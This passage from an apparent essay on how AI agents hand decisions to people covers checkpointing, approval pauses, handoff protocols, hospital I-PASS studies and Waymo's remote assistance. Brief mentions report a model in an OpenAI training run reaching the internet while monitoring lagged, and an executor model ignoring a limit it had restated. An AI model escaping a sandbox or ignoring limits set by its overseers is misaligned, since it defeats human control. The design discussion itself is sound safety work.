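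| Contents | For INV-42 | Who has to include it in LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The conversation with the model, including the tool result about the changed bank details | The developer, by keeping messages in the state |
| Variables | Invoice number, amount, old and new accounts | The developer, by keeping them in the state |
| Position and pending tool calls | The proposed payment, and the question waiting for the manager | LangGraph saves the position and the question; the developer keeps the details of the call |
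| Completed effects, with receipts | Drafted transfer T-981 and the bank's reference for it | The developer, by having each node return its receipts |
| Versions | The code, instructions, tool descriptions and model in use on Thursday | The developer, since the standard fields have no place for them |

Receipts let the software distinguish completed payments from planned ones when a run stops halfway, but they are easy to omit because the agent can finish its work without them. If one node has several side effects, LangChain's *Durable execution* recommends wrapping each in a "task". When the node runs again, LangGraph reuses the saved result of every task that finished. An interrupted task runs again, so a payment inside a task still needs an idempotency key.

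The timing of saves also affects what a crash can lose. In "exit" mode, LangGraph writes a checkpoint only when the run ends, fails or pauses for a person. If the machine crashed mid-run after the agent paid ten invoices, all ten receipts would be lost. In "sync" mode, the Python version waits for each checkpoint to reach the store before it starts the next step, which is slower but suits a payment agent better. The JavaScript version can start the next step before the save finishes, even in "sync" mode, so a crash could still lose recent checkpoints.

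If the agent crashes before the first save, there is no sign that it started. LangChain recommends keeping a separate record of accepted work, such as a line in the company's own database showing that the company gave INV-42 to the agent.

LangGraph can also stop a run when something outside the run requests it, and save a checkpoint to resume from. It waits for the current step to finish first, so a payment already under way will go through. A finance manager who needs an emergency stop would also have to block payments at the bank.

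### What a checkpoint cannot freeze

The outside world keeps changing while the agent waits, so a checkpoint saved on Thursday may be out of date by Monday. Deciding whether a saved state is still valid is a separate problem, and a later section covers an experiment on it.

Credentials can also expire during the pause. The agent's bank login may last an hour, while the manager takes three days to answer. Saving the login in the checkpoint wouldn't renew it and would give a copy to anyone who could read the database. The agent should request a new login when it resumes, which also lets the company refuse if it has withdrawn the agent's authority. Other data in the checkpoint may be sensitive too, and LangGraph encrypts checkpoints only if the developer turns encryption on.

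While one agent is paused, another could pick up INV-42 under a different thread identifier, because the identifier groups one run's checkpoints but doesn't reserve the invoice. To prevent this, the company needs a lock in the invoice system itself, such as a "waiting for finance manager" status that every agent has to check.

Loading an older checkpoint restores the agent's variables to their earlier values but doesn't reverse anything outside the agent, such as payments sent since then. When a developer replays a run from an earlier checkpoint, LangGraph repeats the later steps, including requests to outside services. A developer who replayed Thursday's run to find a bug could send Thursday's payments again. Reversing or compensating for completed steps takes separate work, which a later section discusses.

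### The run state in OpenAI's Agents SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent before it runs a tool. The developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or under a condition such as an amount above €10,000. When the model makes a call that needs approval, the SDK returns the pending call to the application, along with the run state, a snapshot of the unfinished run. The Python edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* shows an application saving the run state as text, reloading it, recording the person's decision and continuing the run.

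A held payment hasn't started, so resuming doesn't repeat it, unlike in the first piece of pseudocode above. But the saved text is only a copy, so if two processes loaded it and both recorded an approval, the agent could pay twice. This is another reason to use an idempotency key. The application also has to store the text. If it crashes before doing so, it loses the paused run, whereas LangGraph would already have written its checkpoint.

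Two settings need care in a payment agent. The first lets a person approve a tool for the rest of the run, and according to the JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, that approval is saved with the run state. A manager who uses it for INV-42 could also be approving every later payment in the same run. The second is the message the model receives after a refusal. Because the run continues, the message should make clear that the agent must not pay INV-42 to either account.

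The run state includes the application's own data, and OpenAI warns developers not to put secrets there. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* also advises developers of cybersecurity agents to "fail closed", which means blocking the action if a review times out. A payment agent could follow the same rule, but the application would have to set and enforce the deadline.

### Replaying a log of completed steps

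Durable execution means logging what a program has done so that its position can be rebuilt after an interruption. LangChain also uses the term for LangGraph's checkpoints, but Temporal and Restate, two systems for running long workflows, rebuild the program's position from the log. In Temporal, the developer writes the sequence of steps as a workflow and puts each interaction with the outside world, such as a payment or a model call, in a separate activity.

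The log for INV-42 might contain four completed activities: the agent read the supplier record, asked the model for an assessment, drafted the transfer and sent the packet to the manager. If the machine then crashes, another machine runs the workflow code from the first line. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* explains that when the code reaches an activity already in the log, Temporal supplies the stored result instead of running the activity again. The manager therefore doesn't get a second packet, and the company doesn't pay for the assessment twice. After the last entry in the log, the workflow runs new activities as usual.

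Replay works only if the code makes the same requests in the same order each time. Temporal gives the example of a reporting workflow that draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is 50 or more. On the first run it draws 84 and starts a timer. During the replay it draws 14 and skips the timer, so its requests no longer match the log and the replay can't continue. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so model calls belong in activities, where the log preserves the first answer.

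Idempotency keys are still necessary with the log because Temporal records an activity only after it finishes or fails. If the machine crashes after the bank accepts the payment but before Temporal records it, Temporal runs the payment again. Vanlightly (2025), in an introduction to durable execution, therefore separates two requirements: the control flow must be deterministic, and the side effects must tolerate duplication.

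Unlike a simple checkpoint, Temporal can log a timer like any other step. In Temporal's pizza order example, the workflow waits 30 minutes before billing the customer. An invoice workflow could wait for the manager until noon on Friday and then apply the timeout rule, even if the server restarted in between. A company that already uses LangGraph may be able to use both, because Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, still a pre-release, can run LangGraph nodes as Temporal activities.

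### When the software changes during the wait

The longer an agent waits, the more likely the company is to release a new version of its software before the answer arrives. *Updating AI Agents safely in production* (Van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026) describes how this can go wrong without any error message. A fraud-detection agent calls a tool that scores transactions from 0 to 10, and the tool returns 8, which is highly suspicious. Before the model receives the score, the company releases a version that scores from 0 to 100. The resumed agent reads the saved 8 as 8 out of 100 and lets the transaction through.

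Changes to instructions or approval rules can have the same effect. For example, the manager's "yes" on Thursday might cover only the amount of INV-42, but a software update on Friday might make a "yes" also confirm the bank account. If the agent resumes under the new version, it will treat the account as verified although nobody has checked it.

Van Dongen and Guardiani recommend keeping each version unchanged and finishing every run on the version that started it, while new versions run alongside. They wrote this on the blog of Restate, which sells software for the purpose, but the fraud example would apply to any agent that resumes from saved history. Restate also stops a run if the new code conflicts with the run's log. That check may not catch the problem in the fraud example, because changing the scale in a tool's description doesn't necessarily change the order of the steps.

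Keeping an old version means keeping its bugs and continuing to apply security updates, and the company may lose the model if an outside provider withdraws it. Restate advertises support for approvals that take "minutes or months", but its technical documentation advises against single functions that run for days or months, because the company must keep the old version until they finish. The documentation recommends splitting the work into smaller pieces with delayed calls. For agents that run for weeks, Temporal's *Worker Versioning* recommends staying on one version and moving to a newer one only at a planned point where the workflow starts a fresh log.

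Sometimes the company has to move a paused run to a newer version because the old one has a serious bug. Restate can restart a run on corrected code while keeping its earlier progress, such as three approvals already given for an insurance claim. That saves the reviewers' time, but somebody should first check that the correction hasn't changed what they approved.

### Choosing a design for the wait

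When the wait is a matter of minutes, the pause built into a company's existing framework is usually enough. The Agents SDK suits agents that need a yes or no before running certain tools. LangGraph suits cases where a question comes up partway through a longer process, or where the reviewer needs to edit the work as well as approve it.

If the wait may last days, the saved state has to be in a database, and either framework can store it there for a single question. Temporal or Restate is worth the extra work when the company also needs deadlines, several approvals in sequence, or recovery from crashes at any point. Developers then have to keep the workflow code deterministic.

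When a new release is likely during the wait, running the old and new versions side by side is the safest of these choices. Temporal and Restate can send each run back to the version it started on. For the Agents SDK, OpenAI recommends storing a version marker with the run state and, for long waits, installing two versions of the SDK in parallel. A LangGraph developer can keep a similar marker in the state, but the application has to act on it. A company with only a few paused invoices could avoid this work by ending those runs before each release, cancelling any drafted transfers, and restarting the runs on the new version. The manager would have to answer again, but the answer would be based on the invoice as it stands that day.

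## How hospitals hand over patients, and a software counterpart

A clear packet and a saved state don't help if nobody takes responsibility for INV-42. Hospitals face this problem at every shift change, when one doctor passes information about a patient, and responsibility for their care, to another. Researchers have counted errors and injuries before and after hospitals adopted I-PASS, a method for these handoffs.

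### The five elements of I-PASS

I-PASS is named for the initials of its five elements. The middle column below follows *Tool: I-PASS*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The last column suggests an equivalent for the invoice.

| Element | What the doctors cover | Equivalent for INV-42 |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Whether the patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher", who could get worse | The payment is on hold and falls due on Friday |
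| Patient summary | What led to the admission, the treatment so far and the current assessment | The changed account and the evidence about it |
| Action list | What needs doing, by when and by whom | Call the supplier before noon on Friday |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What is going on, what might happen and what to do then | If the supplier doesn't answer, keep holding the payment |
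| Synthesis by receiver | The receiving doctor summarises the case, asks questions and restates the main tasks | The finance manager states what they have understood and will do |

The departing doctor supplies the first four elements, which could all go in a written packet, but the synthesis has to come from the person taking over. Suppose a child with severe asthma needs medicine every two hours overnight, and the night doctor repeats this back as every four hours. The day doctor can correct the mistake before going home. Without the restatement, both doctors might think the handoff had gone well. Pilots repeat air traffic controllers' instructions for the same reason.

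Restating the tasks also shows that the night doctor has taken them on. Hospital doctors usually know from the rota who is taking over, so they may not need to discuss it. A finance manager who receives INV-42 without warning may understand the case and still expect a colleague to handle it. An escalation contract should therefore require the recipient to explicitly accept the case as well as restate it.

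### Errors before and after

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, introduced I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They measured errors at each hospital for six months, introduced the method over the next six, and then measured errors for six more, at the same time of year as the first period. They reviewed 10,740 admissions, 5,516 before the change and 5,224 after it.

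At each hospital, a research nurse searched the medical records for suspected errors and collected reports from staff. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% lower |
| Preventable adverse events (injuries due to errors) | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% lower |
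| Non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 | 36% lower |
| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 | Not significant |

After the hospitals adopted the method, they had about one fewer preventable injury for every 70 admissions. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4.

The study did not assign some hospitals to use I-PASS and others to carry on as before, so something else could have reduced errors over the same period. The stable rate of non-preventable adverse events is some evidence against this, because that rate would probably have fallen too if the later patients had been healthier or the nurses had searched less thoroughly.

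Besides changing the format of their handoffs, the hospitals gave trainee doctors a two-hour workshop and a one-hour role-playing session, and senior doctors watched the trainees' handoffs and gave feedback. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which parts of the programme mattered most. Restatement by the receiver became more common at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one of the others, the error rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though this may have been chance. The study is therefore much stronger evidence for the whole programme than for restatement alone.

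A larger follow-up, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023), covered 32 hospitals between 2015 and 2017. It included community hospitals and adult wards. This time, trainee doctors reported each month how many of their patients had been harmed by a poor handoff. Reports of major harm fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year, and reports of minor harm from 17.5 to 9.3, both drops of about 47%. Observers rated 31% of the receivers' syntheses as very good or excellent before the programme and 83% after it.

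The follow-up shows that very different hospitals can get doctors to restate cases well, but its evidence on harm is weaker than the 2014 study's. Only 59% of the surveys came back, and the doctors who reported harm knew that their hospital had adopted I-PASS. The hospitals had also applied to take part, so they were probably keen to improve. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that trains hospitals in handoffs, although statisticians not involved in the company analysed the data.

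Better handoffs don't always lead to measurably healthier patients. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found that eight of nine handoff elements were still better 18 months after surgeons adopted I-PASS, but rates of readmission, urinary infection and blood clots did not change significantly. Those outcomes depend on much besides the handoff, so a real benefit could have been hard to detect.

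### What carries over to an agent

These studies give no basis for predicting how many wrong payments a similar method would prevent. The doctors in a hospital handoff have similar training, usually talk face to face and hand over patients every shift. The finance manager may get one escalation a week from software and read it on a phone between two meetings.

The practice of having the receiver restate the case can reasonably carry over. It would fill a gap in the customer-service products described earlier, which pass on a conversation without any evidence that the representative has understood it. For INV-42, the finance manager might reply:

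> I'm taking INV-42. I'll call the supplier on the number in the signed contract before noon on Friday. Nobody pays either account until I've decided, and transfer T-981 stays unsubmitted.

If the manager had written "the number on the invoice", a check of the reply could catch the mistake before the manager called a fraudster. In a hospital, the departing doctor makes this check. An agent could compare the reply with its packet, but it might misread the reply, and it wouldn't notice its own factual errors. Ordinary software can check the critical points more reliably. For example, the manager could choose the source of the phone number from a list on a form that rejects any choice except the contract.

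A manager in a hurry could also copy the packet's wording into the reply. It would help to ask for something the packet doesn't contain, such as when the manager will make the call. But a manager who had to restate every invoice over €10,000 would probably write the same sentence each time. It is better to ask for restatement only when a person takes over the whole task or when an error would be expensive.

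The agent can also restate the manager's instructions when it gets the task back. If the manager says to pay the old account and the agent replies that it will pay the new one, the manager can correct the mistake. But a model can restate a limit correctly and still ignore it, as one executor did in Sun and colleagues' experiment, so the payment system has to enforce the limit.

### Proposing and accepting a handoff in CHAP

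The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* makes acceptance a separate step in software. Shahid, Suttie and Black of the company Brightbeam AI published draft 0.2 in June 2026. Under its propose-and-accept rule, INV-42 would change hands like this:

1. The agent proposes to hand INV-42 to the finance manager, with a summary of the case.
2. The coordinator, the software that runs the shared workspace, checks that the agent may make this proposal and records it. The task still belongs to the agent.
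3. The manager accepts or declines.
4. If the manager accepts, the coordinator checks that the manager may do so. It then reassigns the task and writes the change to a permanent log.

The coordinator has to complete both parts of its final action or neither, so a crash can't leave INV-42 with a new owner and no record of the change, or with a record of a change that never happened.

The order also prevents the agent from getting rid of a task just by sending a message about it. If nobody accepts INV-42, it still belongs to the agent. But the agent has stopped and can't decide the matter, so the company also needs a timeout rule. CHAP has separate messages for accepting and declining, so if a manager declines at once, the software can ask someone else without waiting for a deadline.

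The log's value as evidence depends on which parts of CHAP a company installs. The core provides tasks and a log. Digital signatures, the procedure for transferring active work, and the link between a participant and a verified login are optional extensions. Without that link, the log might record that "the finance manager" accepted INV-42 when somebody else was using the manager's account.

Accepting a task in CHAP is also easier than restating a case aloud. The manager can accept without reading the summary, and the draft explicitly offers no protection against this. A company could partly address the problem by requiring a restatement and storing it with the task, since CHAP lets companies define their own record types. Two versions of the software, written in different programming languages, pass the same tests, but these check whether the software handles messages correctly, a much less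 demanding measure than the hospital studies' counts of errors and injuries.

Reassigning a task in CHAP doesn't remove the agent's access to the bank. If the agent restarted from an old checkpoint, it could submit transfer T-981 after the manager had taken over. *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026), a discussion paper in the same Internet-Draft format as HEM, proposes a way to prevent this. Each takeover creates a new numbered lease, which is a temporary right to act on the task. The system that carries out the action then rejects any request made under an older lease. The payment system would therefore refuse the agent's transfer because the manager held a newer lease. As of August 2026, Okutomi's code for this was still in development and wasn't connected to an outside system such as a bank.

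### Input required, but from whom?

When a task in the Agent2Agent protocol is waiting for information, its "input required" label shows that someone must act, but not who. INV-42 would have the same label whether nobody had seen the question, a clerk was looking for the supplier's phone number, or the finance manager had promised to decide by noon. This is a reasonable limit for a protocol that connects agents built by different companies, since each company divides its work in its own way. The company has to record each task's owner somewhere else.

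Okutomi argues that a single task state hides who is responsible, especially when people reply late, correct themselves or delegate. The draft therefore keeps two records. One shows whether responsibility has been offered to a participant, accepted, declined, released or fulfilled. The other shows whether the action is running, waiting or finished.

The two records can change independently. If the finance manager goes on leave and releases INV-42, the payment is still waiting, but the responsibility record now shows that it has no owner. An "input required" label alone would not show this change. If the manager instead calls the supplier and confirms the account but the bank rejects the transfer, the two records can show that the question was answered and the payment failed.

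Okutomi also has a rule for delegation. If the manager asks a clerk to call the supplier, the clerk receives an offer and can accept or decline it, while the manager remains responsible for INV-42. A separate service checks that the clerk's authority doesn't exceed the manager's, so accepting the task doesn't give the clerk the power to approve the payment.

The draft also records the responsible person separately from whoever sends the message. If an assistant in the manager's office or the manager's own AI agent replies for the manager, the log would show that the manager was responsible for the answer and that someone or something else sent it.

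### From notification to authority

An escalation about INV-42 can reach the right person and still fail, because that person may not make the decision. An escalation contract should distinguish four stages.

| Stage | What it establishes | Evidence for INV-42 | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified | The message arrived | The packet is on the manager's phone | The manager is asleep |
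| Acknowledged | A person saw it | The manager taps "seen" | The manager assumes a colleague will handle it |
| Accepted | A person took responsibility | The manager replies with a restatement and a time for the call | The person who accepted may not approve payments |
| Authorised to decide | The company's rules allow this person to make the decision | The approval system lists the manager for payments over €10,000 | The manager decides wrongly |

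A system can keep running for hours after an alert. In a training run that OpenAI reported in September 2026, monitoring flagged a problem within 15 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

Authority comes last in the table, but the software should check it before anyone accepts the handover. Otherwise, a clerk could accept INV-42, spend Thursday afternoon on it and then discover that only the finance manager can approve €18,400. HEM settles authority in advance by naming a chain of people, but it has no step in which any of them accepts a handover.

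The stages also affect the timeout rule. If the clock stops when the manager taps "seen", INV-42 could wait indefinitely while everyone assumes the manager is handling it. One clock should therefore run until somebody with authority accepts, and a second until that person decides. The company might allow 30 minutes for acceptance, to find an available owner quickly, and then until noon on Friday for the decision, to give that owner time to reach the supplier.

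Someone who has accepted INV-42 can still fall ill or forget about it. When the second clock runs out, the software should offer the invoice to the next authorised person. Once that person accepts, the first owner should lose the power to decide. Otherwise, the manager could return on Monday and approve a payment that a colleague had refused on Friday.

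## How Waymo's cars ask people for help

A finance manager who accepts INV-42 takes over the whole decision. At Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, a remote worker usually answers only a single question when a driverless taxi needs guidance about something on the road, and the car goes on driving itself. This arrangement failed in San Francisco in December 2025, when answers came late, and in Austin the next month, when an answer was wrong.

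### One question at a time

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car asks a remote worker which lane the cones close. The worker sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. The video and 3D picture serve as the car's context packet, which keeps updating while the worker looks at it.

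Workers can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. Other requests have little to do with driving. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (February 2026), Waymo mentioned checks on whether a car is occupied or needs cleaning. Software sends each request to a worker certified for that type of request. A senior team in the United States handles collisions, contact with the police and towing.

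Nobody watches a particular car. After answering, the worker returns to a pool and may next help a car in another city.

The car keeps control of the driving because a remote person would be too slow. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for workers in the United States and 250 for those abroad, and the worker then needs time to look and reply. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 67 metres in five seconds. The car must therefore brake for a child by itself, and it keeps acting on its own observations while it waits for an answer. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers.

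The car also checks each answer against road conditions when the answer arrives. In one of Waymo's examples, a worker suggested a path, but the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to cross. An invoice agent similarly needs to check current conditions when it acts on an approval that is several days old.

Waymo has one tool that comes closer to remote driving. If a car has stopped next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained worker can prompt it to move off the road at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

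A narrow question is quick to answer, and a company can train and test people on it. But the worker considers only what the car asks about. Someone asked to identify a closed lane has no reason to consider whether the car should be on that street.

### Seventy workers for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half were in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest were in the Philippines. Each week, the cars drove more than four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides.

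*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that the fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars by October and that Waymo planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio of workers to cars, that fleet would need about 470 workers on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer, because its cars ask for help less often per mile as the software improves.

Outsiders can't check whether 70 is enough without knowing how often the cars ask for help. Waymo treats that figure as a trade secret. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the senator wrote to refused to disclose it.

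### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote worker to confirm that they may go. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

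In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

- 12:00: the first lights went dark, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble.
- 15:00: Waymo began recalling some cars because its own depots had lost power.
- 17:00: requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and answers slowed down. Some cars stood waiting at dark junctions.
- 17:55: Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

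Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so some press reports were wrong to say that 1,500 cars had stalled. The count also includes stops for ordinary congestion, so the delayed answers didn't cause all the stops. Over the day, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out.

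More than 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or tow trucks had to retrieve most of the others. The 96% doesn't measure the harm the stops did, because a car that blocks a junction for half an hour and then drives off counts as a success. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

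The SFCTA counted at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, acknowledged that it can't determine the full effect on emergency crews from its records.

The emergency crews also had trouble reaching Waymo. City dispatchers called its hotline 31 times, as KTVU reported in *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes one dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline, which the city used to escalate blocked streets to Waymo, failed at the same time as the cars' own requests for help.

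Some cars also blocked other Waymo cars. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing certain cars first. A worker who sees one car's question at a time can't easily work out that order.

### Why eight people can't answer 6,000 requests

If *λ* requests arrive each hour and each takes *s* hours to answer, *λ* × *s* people are busy on average. Suppose 600 requests arrive each hour and each takes 30 seconds. Then 600 × 30 / 3,600 = 5 people are busy on average. A team of eight could answer up to 960 requests an hour.

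Suppose a power cut raises the number of requests to 6,000 an hour. The eight people still answer 960, so the queue grows by 5,040 an hour. After ten minutes, 840 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait more than 50 minutes. The company would need 50 people just to keep up. If requests fell back to 600 an hour after the first hour, the team could clear only 360 old ones an hour, and the backlog would last another 14 hours.

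A real fleet wouldn't build up such a long queue, because a car stuck at one junction doesn't ask about the next. But if 800 cars asked at once, the eight people would still need 50 minutes to answer them all.

According to its letter, Waymo sets staffing levels using forecasts of trips and records of past requests by city and time of day. This works as long as cars get stuck for unrelated reasons. A power cut can leave hundreds of cars stuck at once, so a company has to plan capacity for many simultaneous requests with the same cause as well as for an average day.

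The same could happen to a company's invoices. Suppose two banks merge and 300 suppliers get new account numbers in one week. Every invoice from them would trigger the rule about changed bank details. At 15 minutes each, the finance manager would need 75 hours to make the phone calls, and a fraudulent change could be anywhere among them.

### Fewer questions or fewer cars

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic lights, so that staff can react sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out. Cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" about a dark light, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city officials (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also said that it now ranks operational problems by priority and can bring in more staff during major incidents, but it gave the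 city no staffing numbers.

Marking the area replaces hundreds of answers with one decision. It also removes a check that Waymo once thought worthwhile, and Waymo hasn't published how often a worker told a car not to go. For the merged banks, the finance manager could get an official list of old and new account numbers from the bank and let the agent pay invoices that match it. Telling the agent to accept all new accounts that week would be quicker, but the agent would then pay the fraudulent one too.

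Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said in its reply to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, adds staff, moves requests to another centre or makes fewer cars available. An invoice agent could likewise stop opening new invoices when more than, say, 20 are waiting for the manager. This would keep the queue short, but it would mean paying some ordinary bills late.

The hotline needs its own capacity so that a surge in routine questions can't block an emergency call. KQED reported that, starting in July 2026, a California law would require driverless car operators to let emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds.

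### A wrong answer about a school bus

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating a case in which the answer came quickly but was wrong. Its preliminary findings are in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus.

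An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Markey's office asked whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The lack of a US licence seems an unlikely explanation because the worker was in Michigan, and an outdated picture seems unlikely because the stop arms stayed out throughout. The worker may have misread the video or pressed the wrong button.

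Better answers from remote workers would solve only part of Waymo's trouble with school buses, which also has other causes. In December 2025, the company recalled software that could make a car stop for a bus and then drive past it. In November 2026, the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, began examining whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had reported the update complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

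Waymo designed the car to refuse unsafe suggestions, but Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this protection. The protection works best when the car can detect the danger itself, as with the cyclist. In Austin, the car asked about the same fact it needed to judge the answer, so it had no firm basis for rejecting a "No".

### When the person is mistaken

An escalation contract should assume that some answers will be wrong and limit the harm a single wrong answer can do. In the school-bus case, a mistaken "No" is much more dangerous than a mistaken "Yes", because it sends the car past children crossing the road, while a mistaken "Yes" only makes the car wait for a bus that isn't loading anyone. The contract could accept one person's "Yes" but require a second person to confirm a "No".

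Asking for a second opinion on every answer would take a lot more staff time. In the invented example above, it would raise the average load from 5 people to 10, more than the 8 on duty. The second person should have different evidence where possible, since two people looking at the same blurred video may make the same mistake.

"Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. Two separate questions, each with a "can't tell" option, would make a mistake easier to notice, because the car could compare a "not a school bus" answer with its own sensor data. A finance manager should likewise confirm the amount of INV-42 and the bank account separately.

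The person also needs a way to take an answer back. This is rarely possible on the road, because a car may act on an answer within a second. A company can hold an approved payment for an hour before sending it, which gives the manager time to notice a mistake. The contract then has to include how the manager cancels the payment and who cancels it if the manager has gone home.

After a wrong answer, somebody has to find out why it was wrong. Waymo immediately withdraws a worker's certificate after a mistake and requires retraining. This takes a careless worker off live requests, but it could also discourage people from reporting their own errors. By contrast, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, investigates the cause of an error and may change its tools or procedures. If the finance manager approved a fraudulent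 account because the packet showed only the new number, retraining the manager would not fix the packet, and the next manager could make the same mistake.

### What the car does while it waits

A car that waits for help can cause problems while it waits. In the power cut, a car waiting for permission to cross a junction blocked it. This can also happen without a power cut, as on 1 March 2026, when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) presents this as evidence of the limits of remote supervision when a car has to move urgently.

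Driverless vehicles need a fallback for when nobody answers their request for help. Aurora's trucks perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if a remote worker doesn't respond for any reason. Waymo's letter describes a similar fallback for a lost or unstable connection. But Waymo attributes the delays during the power cut to the number of requests, and a rule about lost connections wouldn't help a car whose request is waiting in a queue. A contract therefore needs a timeout rule that applies whatever the reason for the lack of response.

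Pulling over can be dangerous, as a collision in San Francisco showed in October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay put after a similar crash.

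After most minor crashes, moving to the kerb protects the passengers and clears the road. But if a person is under the car, any movement can injure them further. The software followed its rule for a safe stop without detecting the person, whose presence made the rule unsafe. A fallback should therefore specify conditions to check first and a different action if the agent can't check them. After a crash, the car could stay still and call for help unless it has good evidence that nobody is underneath or close by.

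Waymo's letter describes cars that pull over after a collision with or without confirmation from a person, but the practice appears to be more flexible. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, it stopped in its lane almost immediately, according to the NTSB. A remote worker called emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries.

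### From traffic to software

Capacity is an even greater concern for software agents than for cars. A car stuck at a junction can't ask about the next junction until it moves, but an invoice agent can set INV-42 aside and escalate 50 more invoices. A company can also start a thousand copies of an agent much faster than it can train one more reviewer.

Software agents can cause harm by waiting, though the harm is often harder to see. An invoice agent that pauses before drafting a transfer does little damage until the bill falls due. If it pauses while it has the supplier database locked, nobody in accounts can work. A fixed fallback, such as cancelling all pending transfers when nobody answers, can also cause harm. It would stop a fraudulent payment, but it could also cancel a tax payment due that day. The company has to decide what the agent does while it waits for each kind of work separately.

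Other features of Waymo's system depend on conditions specific to driving. A car's question may resolve itself in seconds because the truck ahead drives away, but waiting won't resolve the doubt about the changed account on INV-42. Waymo can send questions to whoever is free because each exchange is short. A phone check that may take until Friday needs an owner who sees it through.

A payment agent shouldn't have the car's full freedom to overrule people either. A car must be able to reject advice to drive into a cyclist, since nobody else can react in time. A payment agent can wait, so it should be able to overrule people only when doing so is more cautious. It may hold back an approved payment and ask again if the account has changed, but it must not pay INV-42 if the manager refuses it.

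## An experiment in finishing interrupted work without restarting

An agent that gets a task back has to continue from wherever the work now stands. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for doing this when one model takes over from another.

Their example also uses an invoice numbered INV-42, but without the changed bank details. A user asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The agent selects INV-42, the user confirms, and the payment goes through. A second model then takes over before the receipt has gone out. If the second model starts again from the user's request, it will pay INV-42 a second time. If it sees the payment and reports success, nobody will send the receipt.

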